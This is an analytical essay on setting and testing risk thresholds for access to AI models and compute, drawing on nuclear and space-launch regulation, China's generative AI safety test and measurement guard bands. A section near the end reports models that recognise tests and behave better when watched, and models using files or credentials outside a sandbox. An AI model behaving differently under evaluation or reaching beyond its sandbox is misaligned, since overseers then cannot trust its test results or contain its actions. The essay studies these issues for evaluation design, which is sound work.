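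Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which seems right. A regulator can still use such a model to find out which assumptions its threshold depends on. In the 50-group example, the hard tasks exceed the limit if 50 groups would try, but not if only five would. The regulator can publish both results, explain which number it chose, and invite people with better information about attackers to correct it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks for this purpose. These are diagrams of linked probabilities, and analysts can update the whole diagram when evidence changes one part.

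### A rule from costs and benefits

Where does the tolerable probability come from in the first place? The simplest answer compares the two errors a gate can make. Let *B* be the benefit of admitting a safe applicant and *L* the loss from admitting a harmful one, both measured against refusal. If the probability of harm is *p*, admission is worth this much on average:

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

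Admission is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If a wrong admission does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the limit is 1/100, or 1%. Of 1,000 applicants exactly at this limit, on average 990 are safe and bring a total benefit of 990*B*, while ten are harmful and do 10 × 99*B* of harm, which is also 990*B*.

*L* is usually the hardest number to estimate, and a tenfold error in it changes the limit by roughly a factor of ten.

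| Loss from a wrong admission | Highest acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 9.9 × *B* | 9.2% |
| 99 × *B* | 1% |
| 990 × *B* | 0.1% |

The limit varies about 90-fold between the top and bottom rows. An applicant with a 2% chance of causing harm passes in the first row and fails in the other two, even if everyone agrees on the 2%.

Choosing the middle row sets the limit too high if the regulator thinks the three values of *L* are equally likely. The average loss is then about 366*B*, because the largest value dominates, and the limit falls to 0.27%. Under this rule, uncertainty about how bad the harm could be is a reason for a stricter threshold. But if the regulator counts every worse disaster that someone can imagine, the limit approaches zero and nobody is approved. The regulator therefore has to decide which disasters are credible enough to count.

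The applicant and the public will also put different values into the formula. A company counts its own revenue in *B* and only the part of *L* that it expects to pay for. For a public gate, *B* should include benefits to users and *L* should include losses to third parties, which is one reason to agree with Koessler and her co-authors about who should choose the number. The rule also assumes enough supply for everyone who passes. When supply is short, admitting one applicant has the further downside of turning away another.

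### How nuclear regulators chose their numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the best-documented set of explicit risk numbers, and its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces where they came from. In 1973, staff at its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that a serious accident, defined as one that exceeded certain radiation doses, should happen less than once in a million years of operating a reactor. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a statutory body of outside experts, proposed the same limit for accidents as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner, which made its proposal far more permissive.

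After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the committee drafted a full set of trial goals. Most paired an upper limit that no plant should exceed with a lower goal to aim for. For delayed cancer deaths, the committee compared nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so it proposed an upper limit of 10 deaths from nuclear power for the same output and a goal of fewer than 2.

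The committee also tentatively proposed that operators spend up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to avert an early death. It gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as about 4,000 deaths.

The committee's goal was no more than one melt of the reactor fuel per 10,000 reactor-years. It doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that the frequency was far below that, given sabotage, earthquakes and simultaneous failures, so from the start it also set a separate limit on large releases of radiation after a melt.

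The NRC built on this work in its 1986 policy, which measures reactor risk against the risks people already face. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living near a plant should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. For cancer deaths, the figure is 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains how the reactor limits are derived from these health objectives.

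The NRC's cancer objective allows a nuclear plant to add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying of cancer. If about two people in 1,000 die of cancer each year, the permitted addition is two in a million. That is too small to detect in a town's health records, so the NRC uses a subsidiary goal for something engineers can estimate: damage to the reactor core should occur no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Suppose a core-damage accident would give a nearby resident a four-in-1,000 chance of fatal cancer. The resident's yearly risk would then be four in ten million, a fifth of the permitted amount. The four-in-1,000 figure links core damage to deaths, just as expert judgement links a hacking test to successful attacks. Nuclear engineers have far better evidence for their link, because they understand the physics of the reactor and can test its parts.

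These numbers come from a policy statement rather than a regulation, although the statement influenced later decisions, such as when to require improvements at existing plants. When NRC staff proposed revising the policy in 2000, the commissioners told them to state that the goals are "goals" and not limits. The commissioners also refused to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right. The thresholds therefore do not by themselves determine whether an applicant is approved, and a rule that used them to refuse applicants would apply them more strictly than the NRC did.

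Setting the threshold as a share of background risk gives a reason for the number, but it would be awkward for AI. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a 0.1% allowance would be hundreds of millions. Reactors don't increase car crashes or most cancers, but AI may itself increase cybercrime, which would increase the allowance.

### The nuclear reforms since 2025

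In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set deadlines for licensing decisions. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) describes two changes that affect how much risk the agency accepts. The order called for new radiation limits that don't rely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even a tiny dose adds some cancer risk, or on the principle that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". It also pressed the NRC to consider economic and national-security benefits. In the cost-benefit rule, the first change could lower the estimated *L* and the second raises *B*.

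Part 53, a new optional licensing route that the NRC finalised in March 2026, no longer uses the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable". Applicants under it propose their own overall measures of risk and the levels they intend to meet, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). This suits reactors so different from existing ones that core damage may be the wrong measure. But because applicants propose the threshold, the regulator needs enough skilled staff to challenge a lenient one.

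The NRC has been losing such staff. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, an NRC commissioner says the people leaving are the most senior and experienced. The article covers an October 2026 rule that lets applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. Opponents feared the rule would lower standards, partly because those projects use different risk thresholds. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet every existing requirement and that its reviews will remain independent.

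According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency's chairman said a broader proposal from July would remove "unnecessary conservatism". He expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of the year. In November the NRC also narrowed the role of the advisory committee that had drafted the first safety goals. The committee will lose its power both to recommend new rules and to receive an answer within 90 days unless significant objections arrive by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

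Each of these steps can change how much risk the system accepts, even if the 0.1% figure stays the same. A plant that would have failed before could pass under a less conservative radiation model or a more generous reading of the applicant's data.

### The limit for space launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches in the United States, limits expected casualties (deaths and serious injuries) among the public. The FAA originally took its limit from the US Air Force, which wanted launches from its ranges to be no more dangerous to people below than ordinary aircraft. That limit was 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and blast.

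In 2016 the FAA replaced its three separate risk limits of 30 per million each with a single limit of 100 per million, a change that Koessler and colleagues cite. The FAA argued, in part, that the calculations were too uncertain to justify more than one significant digit. The total permitted risk rose only from 90 to 100 per million, but for a launch whose risk came almost entirely from debris, the permitted risk more than tripled.

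The launch limit applies to each launch and the core-damage goal applies to each reactor in each year, so neither caps the total risk nationwide. At 200 launches a year, all exactly at the limit, the expected toll would be one casualty every 50 years. If 100 reactors just met the core-damage goal, they would produce one damaged core a century on average. Executive Order 14300 aims to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, and with four times as many such reactors the average would be one every 25 years. A limit per AI model would also leave the total risk uncapped, and the number of models grows much faster than the number of reactors.

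### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Criminals attacked computer systems long before AI, and a developer can hardly be responsible for all such attacks. For harms that predate AI, Koessler and her co-authors usually prefer to limit the marginal risk, which is the increase over a baseline. They would set the limit as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), developers care about the increase because their safety frameworks are not mainly meant for models that are only as good as existing tools.

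The difficulty is choosing a baseline. It could be a world without modern AI, the technology of a fixed year, the developer's previous model, or the most dangerous model a rival has already released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say which they use.

The choice of rule matters more with every release. Suppose there would be ten successful attacks a year without AI, and that attackers always use the most helpful model available. One rule lets a model add one attack a year to the original ten. Another lets each model add one attack a year to the total the best existing model already allows. A third lets each model add 10% to the current total.

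| Successive releases, each at its limit | Fixed baseline | Rising baseline, one more attack | Rising baseline, 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 11 | 20 | 26 |

Every developer in the last two columns can truthfully say that its model added little risk. Under the third rule, risk also grows exponentially. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this growth and calls comparison with existing models a slippery slope, especially for models whose weights anyone can download.

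*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to rivals' models in this way. Anthropic said in its framework at the time that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause but promised to stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues point out that this approach lets the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. They also suspect a commercial motive, since safeguards take time and money that a careless rival saves.

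European transport regulators use a rule that sounds similar, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline gets safer over time for trains, but it gets more dangerous for AI misuse, where the most dangerous model available sets it.

When the danger is a single catastrophe, measuring marginal risk can perversely make a reckless developer look safer because its rivals are equally reckless. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. With two of them, the probability of catastrophe is 96%. The third raises it to 99.2%, so its marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points.

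### When the capability is already available

Defenders of marginal risk reply that if anyone can already download a model that does the same thing, refusing another one inconveniences honest users and barely slows an attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a release adds minimal risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It also warns that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, and recommends new tests after any material change.

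The reply depends on facts that a developer can rarely confirm. The developer has to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, though companies struggle to assess even their own models and safeguards. Attackers must also know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it easily. And having both models must be no more useful to attackers than having either one alone, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because models have different strengths.

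The reply fails for some harms even if all of this is true. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice does more damage as more people use it, whatever its competitors do. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, having both almost doubles the risk.

If refused attackers can go to a rival, so can refused honest customers, so under the cost-benefit rule availability elsewhere reduces *B* as well as *L*. Suppose 90% of both groups would switch. Both quantities then fall by 90%, and with *L* at 99 times *B* the limit stays at 1%. Availability justifies a looser threshold only if attackers switch more readily than honest customers. If 99% of attackers and 90% of honest customers would switch, the limit rises to 9.2%. Determined criminals may well switch more readily, but an applicant who relies on this should have to show it.

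A regulator can admit a release on the grounds that its capability was already available and still keep the baseline from rising. It can define the baseline as the tools available on a fixed date, such as the end of 2023, and record every release's full increase over that baseline, including the releases it admits as exceptions. The next applicant is then measured against the same baseline, and the running total shows when the exceptions have reached the amount of harm the regulator said it would tolerate.

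## Testing an applicant against the threshold

An eligibility threshold applies to a true value, such as the share of all risky questions that a model would answer safely. Testers see only a sample, so by chance an unsafe applicant may pass (a wrong admission) or a safe one may fail (a wrong refusal). China's test for public generative AI services is a useful example because the number of questions, the pass marks and the method are published.

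### The Chinese test

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, set out the test in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The current version is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025, keeps most of the earlier figures, and is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

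The standard lists 31 types of risk, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, nine kinds of discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The provider writes a bank of questions likely to draw out such content and updates it at least once a month. People check the model's answers to one random sample of the questions, and software checks its answers to another. Two smaller banks test whether the model refuses the right questions.

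| What the test measures | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each sample |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The test in the last row prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions cover subjects on which a cautious developer might block too much, such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health.

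Only the 90% figure appears in the main text of the current standard. The sample sizes and refusal rates, which were requirements in the 2024 document, are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The 90% figure applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a model that just passes may give users bad answers to fewer than one in ten risky questions.

Under the 2024 document, the provider could run the test itself or hire an outside agency, and it submitted the report when it filed its service with the authorities. Filing allows a provider to offer the service to the public in mainland China. Other companies could build public services only on a filed model. The pass marks were less strict than they look, because a provider that failed an item could continue its application by showing that another measure worked equally well or explaining how it planned to comply later. CSET, the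 Georgetown University research centre that translated both documents, considers it unclear how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

### How a near miss passes

Suppose that 88% of a model's answers to questions of this kind are acceptable, so it ought to fail. On a random sample of 1,000 questions it will score 880 on average, but the score depends partly on which questions come up. The standard deviation of the measured rate is

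√(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0103, or about one percentage point.

To pass, the model has to score two points above its true rate. The chance of that is about 3%.

A developer that can repeat the test and report only its best score is much more likely to pass. If the attempts are independent, with fresh questions each time, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about 0.973<sup>10</sup>, or 76%, so the developer has about a one in four chance of getting at least one pass.

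| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing in one attempt | Chance of passing at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 88% | 3% | 24% |
| 89% | 17% | 84% |
| 90% | 53% | Over 99% |
| 91% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 92% | 99% | Over 99% |

When the pass mark is 90%, a model with a true rate of 90% has about an even chance of passing in one attempt. With ten attempts, a model with a true rate of a little over 88% has the same chance, so allowing ten attempts lowers the pass mark by nearly two points in practice.

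The Chinese standard does not limit the number of attempts. It also suggests using the question bank to improve the model and then testing it again. If the improvement makes the model safer in general, the second score is fair. But the model may only have learned to handle the 2,000 questions in the bank, and testing it on another sample from the same bank can't distinguish between the two cases. Monthly updates to the bank help only to the extent that the new questions differ from the old ones.

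A gatekeeper can deal with both problems by keeping a set of questions that developers never see and requiring developers to report every attempt. It can also raise the pass mark for applicants who want several tries. With a mark of 91%, the chance that the 88% model passes at least once in ten attempts falls below 2%. But a model with a true rate of 91%, which should pass under the original rule, would then fail nearly half its attempts.

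Requiring a pass in two samples gives some protection, but less than it would if the samples were independent. With independent samples, and people and software that judged equally well, the 88% model would pass both less than once in 1,000 tries. But two random samples of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 share about 500 questions, so a lucky draw in one makes a lucky draw in the other more likely.

The refusal tests are less precise because they use smaller samples. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse is also two percentage points below its pass mark, but because the test has only 300 questions, the model passes about one time in ten.

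### What an average can hide

The 90% pass mark is an average over all 31 risks, so a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. The bank may contain as few as 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism, and about 25 of those would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that failed all 25 but gave acceptable answers to 95% of the other questions would score 92.6%.

A separate pass mark for each risk would not be a reliable remedy, because 25 questions per risk are too few. If a model's true rate is 90%, its score on 25 questions has a standard deviation of six percentage points, so good models would often fail and bad ones would often pass. With 31 tests, even a safe model would probably fail at least one by chance. A better design would use many more questions for the few risks that could do the most damage and leave the rest in the average.

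### Harms too rare to test for

A 10% failure rate may be tolerable when the failures are tactless or inaccurate answers, but when a failure means helping with a serious attack, the limit might have to be one in 10,000 attempts. Showing that a model meets the stricter limit takes a very large test. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is lower needs this chance to be 5% or less, which takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

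As a rule of thumb, a model that has no failures in *n* trials could still have a failure rate as high as 3/*n*. A model that refuses all 300 questions in China's refusal test could therefore still answer up to 1% of the questions it should refuse. With 1,000 questions, that figure would fall to 0.3%.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker whose program tries 30,000 different prompts against a model that fails once in 10,000 has a 95% chance of at least one success. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble what people will really ask, whereas a skilled attacker looks for the unusual questions that work. A test of 30,000 ordinary prompts would be weak evidence of how well the model resists such an attacker.

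Nuclear regulators cannot run a reactor for 30,000 years to check a limit of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, so engineers test the parts and calculate the risk for the whole reactor. An AI developer could try something similar. If a model and a separate filter each fail to stop 1% of dangerous requests, and they fail independently, one request in 10,000 gets past both. About 300 trials of each safeguard with no failures would support the 1% figures. But the failures may not be independent, because a prompt disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter. Testers would have to run the filter on requests that got past the model, and a good model lets few through.

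### Leaving a safety margin

Laboratories that check products against legal limits have a standard way of handling measurement error. JCGM 106, a guide from a joint committee of international measurement bodies, sets out the method, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished the guide as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The simplest rule accepts any product whose measured value is within the limit. If the measured value is right at the limit, a decision to accept or reject the product has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

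The alternative is to accept only measurements that clear the limit by a *safety margin*, which the guide calls a guard band. The size of the margin depends on the standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation used to describe the measurement error. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 10% and the standard uncertainty is one percentage point. A gatekeeper that wants at most a 5% chance of accepting an applicant over the limit multiplies the uncertainty by 1.645, so it accepts only results below

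10% − 1.645 × 1% ≈ 8.4%.

These figures are close to those of the Chinese test. Its 90% pass mark allows at most 10% failures, and its 1,000 questions give an uncertainty of 0.95 percentage points. The same margin would raise its pass mark to about 91.6%.

A common industrial standard sets the margin at twice the uncertainty. Here, that would mean accepting results up to 8%, which would keep the chance of a wrong acceptance to at most 2.3%. A gatekeeper can also choose the acceptable chance of error first, using the cost-benefit rule for setting thresholds, and then derive the margin. Limiting the chance of a wrong acceptance to 1%, for example, lowers the cut-off to about 7.7%. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from Britain's accreditation body, includes worked examples of deriving the margin this way.

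The price of the margin is more wrong refusals.

| True failure rate | Within the 10% limit? | Passes if the cut-off is 10% | Passes if the cut-off is 8.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Yes | 99.9% | 91% |
| 8% | Yes | 98% | 64% |
| 9% | Yes | 84% | 26% |
| 10% | Just | 50% | 5% |
| 11% | No | 16% | 0.4% |

Without the margin, the gate admits about one in six applicants whose true failure rate is 11%. With the margin, it admits almost none of them, but it also turns away about three-quarters of applicants whose true failure rate is 9%, which is within the limit.

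The number of mistakes this produces depends on how many applicants are close to the limit. If most are far from it, the margin causes few mistakes. But a developer that knows the pass mark has a reason to stop making its model safer once it expects to pass, so applicants may well cluster where mistakes are most common.

A larger test reduces both errors. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the uncertainty, which moves the cut-off from 8.4% to about 9.2%. An applicant with a true failure rate of 8% then passes 99% of the time instead of 64%. For the Chinese test, people would have to judge 4,000 answers, which is expensive but would probably cost a developer less than having a safe model rejected. A gatekeeper could offer the longer test to any applicant that narrowly fails the short one, provided it sets both cut-offs in advance.

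The margin can also protect the person being measured. In the guide's example, police enforce a 100 km/h limit with a radar gun that has an uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. The same reasoning could apply when a gatekeeper wants to withdraw a permission. With a 10% limit and a 5% chance of error, the gatekeeper would admit new applicants below 8.4% and expel existing ones only above 11.6%. A result between the two does not justify either step, so the rule should specify what happens next, such as a longer test within a month.

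### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 against one of the thresholds in its safety policy, which is reached when AI doubles the pace of the company's research progress. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the central estimate of the speedup was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the data gave 2 or more. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but thezvi objected that estimates like these cannot rule out a doubling.

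Whether Anthropic was right depends on how sure it must be that the true value is below 2, which the threshold doesn't specify. If a best estimate below 2 is enough, 1.88 passes. If the company must be 95% sure, the estimate would have to be below roughly 1.7, and 1.88 clearly fails. The stricter rule makes more sense for a threshold meant to trigger precautions before a danger arrives. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

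The biological tests of the same model had no clear pass mark. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that these results fell short of the next biology threshold, but asked what number would have reached it. A developer that hasn't chosen a cut-off beforehand can treat each new result as a modest step up from the last one, and never conclude that a model has crossed the threshold.

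### Tests that miss part of what a model can do

A safety margin covers only random error. The guide to conformity assessment assumes that testers have already corrected for every significant known bias, which in AI testing is usually harder than allowing for random error.

A test can be biased because it fails to draw out a model's full ability, and when it tests for dangerous abilities, this bias always favours the applicant. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's abilities depend on its context, its prompts and the tools connected to it. A model that fails a hacking task when asked once may succeed with a better prompt, a code interpreter and 50 attempts.

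Scoring rules can matter just as much. When Vals AI, an independent tester, evaluated Claude Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards blocked many tasks related to biology and cybersecurity, so older Claude models took over. On one benchmark, they helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 22.9% with this help and 10.7% if the assisted tasks count as failures. That 12.2-point difference is more than four times the standard error from having only 262 tasks, which is about 2.6 points. Neither score shows what Fable 5.1 could do for someone who got round its safeguards, which is the information needed for a gate concerned with misuse.

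Besides the pass mark, the rule should therefore specify which tools the model has during the test, how many attempts it gets at each task, how much computing power it can use, and whether its safeguards are on. Otherwise two developers can report scores on the same benchmark that are not comparable.

### Changes after the test

A passing result applies only to the version tested. The outside evaluator METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic later released. That difference made the test stricter, but in another case the released model could be more capable than the one tested.

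Developers can also change the filters around a model without changing the model itself, as The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out about Fable 5. A score measured without the filters is for a product the public can't use, and a score measured with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. The adjustments can be large. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says its safeguards are equally robust.

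China's standard calls for providers to have a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after "important" updates, but does not define "important". A gatekeeper could avoid arguments over which updates count by approving a named version with a named set of tools and safeguards, and listing in advance the changes that require a new test. Small updates could need only a short check with new questions. Since many small updates can add up to a large one, the rule should also require a full test after a fixed period.

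### Models that recognise a test

Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes an early case from 2025. The model showed signs of recognising a test about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test recognition explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic could not rule out that test recognition also partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

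The problem has grown since then. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. In November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic said this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. The difficulty affects both the public and restricted versions because they share an underlying model.

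This makes some encouraging results hard to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop is too large to be explained by sampling error. Much of it is probably due to better behaviour, but some could come from the model recognising the scenarios as tests, and the percentages alone do not show how much.

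Asking more questions would not help. Suppose a model misbehaves in 12% of real cases but in only 2% of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 60% of the test questions. Its measured rate will be

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%.

That is well below the 10% limit and the stricter cut-off of 8.4%, so the model passes even though its true rate is over the limit. Using a million questions instead of 1,000 would reduce the random error but would not correct the underestimate.

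Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable correction either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic supplements its tests with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and studies of the model's internal workings. A gatekeeper can ask for the same kinds of evidence, and can test with tasks taken from real work, which are harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary use. It can also make the first approval temporary and compare the test results with what monitoring finds once people are using the model. That comparison comes too late for misbehaviour that would be catastrophic the first time, so a good test score should count for less when deciding whether to approve a model that poses such a risk.

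## Dividing a limited supply among those who qualify

When supply runs short, the gatekeeper has to choose among applicants it has already judged safe enough.

| Method | Whom it rewards | Whom it tends to shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Those who expect to earn most from the resource | Universities, charities, start-ups without investors |
| Queue | Those who apply early and can afford to wait | Newcomers and people with a sudden need |
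| Lottery | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, including the applicants with most to offer |
| Expert merit review | Strong proposals and established records | Outsiders and unusual projects |
| Risk-weighted score | Those who measure well on safety and benefit | Those whose risk is hard to measure |
| Official discretion | Those whom officials know and value | Those without contacts |

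Commercial sellers usually allocate chips by price, which directs the chips to profitable uses but doesn't reflect harm to third parties. Officials using their discretion can respond to circumstances that no formula covers, such as an emergency, but applicants they refuse can't easily tell why. Official discretion plays a part in choosing the "trusted partners" that receive some restricted models early under US Executive Order 14409.

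A lottery is cheap to run, and applicants who have passed the eligibility test gain nothing by exaggerating, though they can improve their odds by entering more than once. If 100 entries compete for 20 places, each has a 20% chance, but a company that submits five of them through shell firms has about a two in three chance of winning at least one place.

A risk-weighted score uses the most of the gatekeeper's information, so measurement error affects it most. Suppose two models give bad answers to 5% and 6% of risky questions. If each is tested on a separate sample of 1,000 such questions, the worse model gets the better score about one time in six. A gatekeeper could treat scores that close as ties and draw lots.

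### The admission rule when supply is short

When supply is plentiful, admission is worthwhile if the probability of harm, *p*, is below *B* / (*B* + *L*), where *B* is the benefit of admitting a safe applicant and *L* the loss from admitting a harmful one. When supply is short, admitting one applicant also means turning away another. Let *V* be what the next applicant in line would be worth on average, after subtracting the harm it might do. Admission is then worthwhile only if

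(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L* > *V*

which means

*p* < (*B* − *V*) / (*B* + *L*)

With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, the limit is 1% if nobody else is waiting and 0.2% if the next applicant is worth 0.8.

An applicant worth 0.8 could have the same *B* and *L* and a 0.2% chance of causing harm, since 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 99 = 0.8. The stricter limit then equals the competitor's own risk. When all applicants offer the same benefit and could do the same damage, the rule admits the safest ones until the supply runs out.

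Ranking by safety alone can favor the wrong applicant when benefits differ. Approving an applicant with *B* = 3 and a 1% chance of the same harm has an expected value of 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 99 = 1.98, more than twice that of approving the safer applicant. Applicants also ask for different amounts of compute, so a gatekeeper should compare expected value per chip-hour.

Scarcity therefore justifies a stricter test even if nobody has become more dangerous, and new capacity weakens that justification. In July 2026 the EU's supercomputing body invited bids to build and run large new computing sites, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). If such sites open with spare capacity, *V* falls towards zero, and an applicant with a 0.5% risk who was rightly refused before should be admitted. The limit should still not rise above 1%, because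 leaving a machine idle is better than giving it to a user who would do more harm than good on average.

A gatekeeper can separate the two reasons by publishing both an eligibility threshold, which changes only when estimates of benefit and harm change, and a cut-off that moves with supply. If it publishes only the 0.2%, people may mistake a strict limit caused by a temporary shortage for a finding about safety, and the limit may stay in place after the shortage ends. The scarcity argument is also weaker for access to models than for chips, because *V* is zero when one customer's access displaces nobody else's.

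### What public compute programmes ask of applicants

Public programmes that give researchers computing time mostly rely on expert review to decide who gets it. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) combines federal supercomputers with cloud credits from companies. It began as a two-year pilot in 2024, and the National Science Foundation has now backed it with a five-year, $35 million agreement, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes US universities, non-profits, public agencies, and small businesses with federal grants among those who may apply. Applicants describe their project in three pages and justify the amount of computing they want.

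The first call from the NAIRR Pilot favoured projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". This preference was based on a project's subject and did not measure its risk. A study of how to break a model's safeguards would fit the theme but could still be dangerous. A later call, which appears in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, lists broader themes, including scientific discovery, open-source models and training scholars in responsible use.

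According to the UK government, projects using Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. For a call for science projects that closed in December 2025, the government had independent experts judge whether projects fitted its priorities, were ambitious and needed more computing power. They also considered "ethical or responsible research". Companies that use the AIRR also undergo due diligence, according to Sovereign AI, a British programme that invests in AI firms and offers them computing time.

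The AIRR also releases its computing time in stages. Newcomers can get up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, published by the public research funder UKRI. Applicants for a larger award should already have used a small one. If they haven't, the first month serves as a trial, and UKRI withholds the rest until the project proves feasible. A gatekeeper could use the same arrangement to check for misuse before releasing a full allocation. Applicants for the larger awards also review one another's bids, which reduces the need for outside experts but gives each reviewer a reason to mark rivals down.

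In the EU, EuroHPC JU offers free computing time through its AI Factories. In return, users acknowledge the resource in publications, help publicise results and write a final report. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) mentions a focus on ethical AI. EuroHPC (2025) sets aside up to 30% of its computing time for small AI companies. Those that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council skip the evaluation and get priority. Other businesses can pay for what they use, according to a grants listing from Granted. EuroHPC therefore allocates computing time through a combination of merit review, priority for selected firms, and price.

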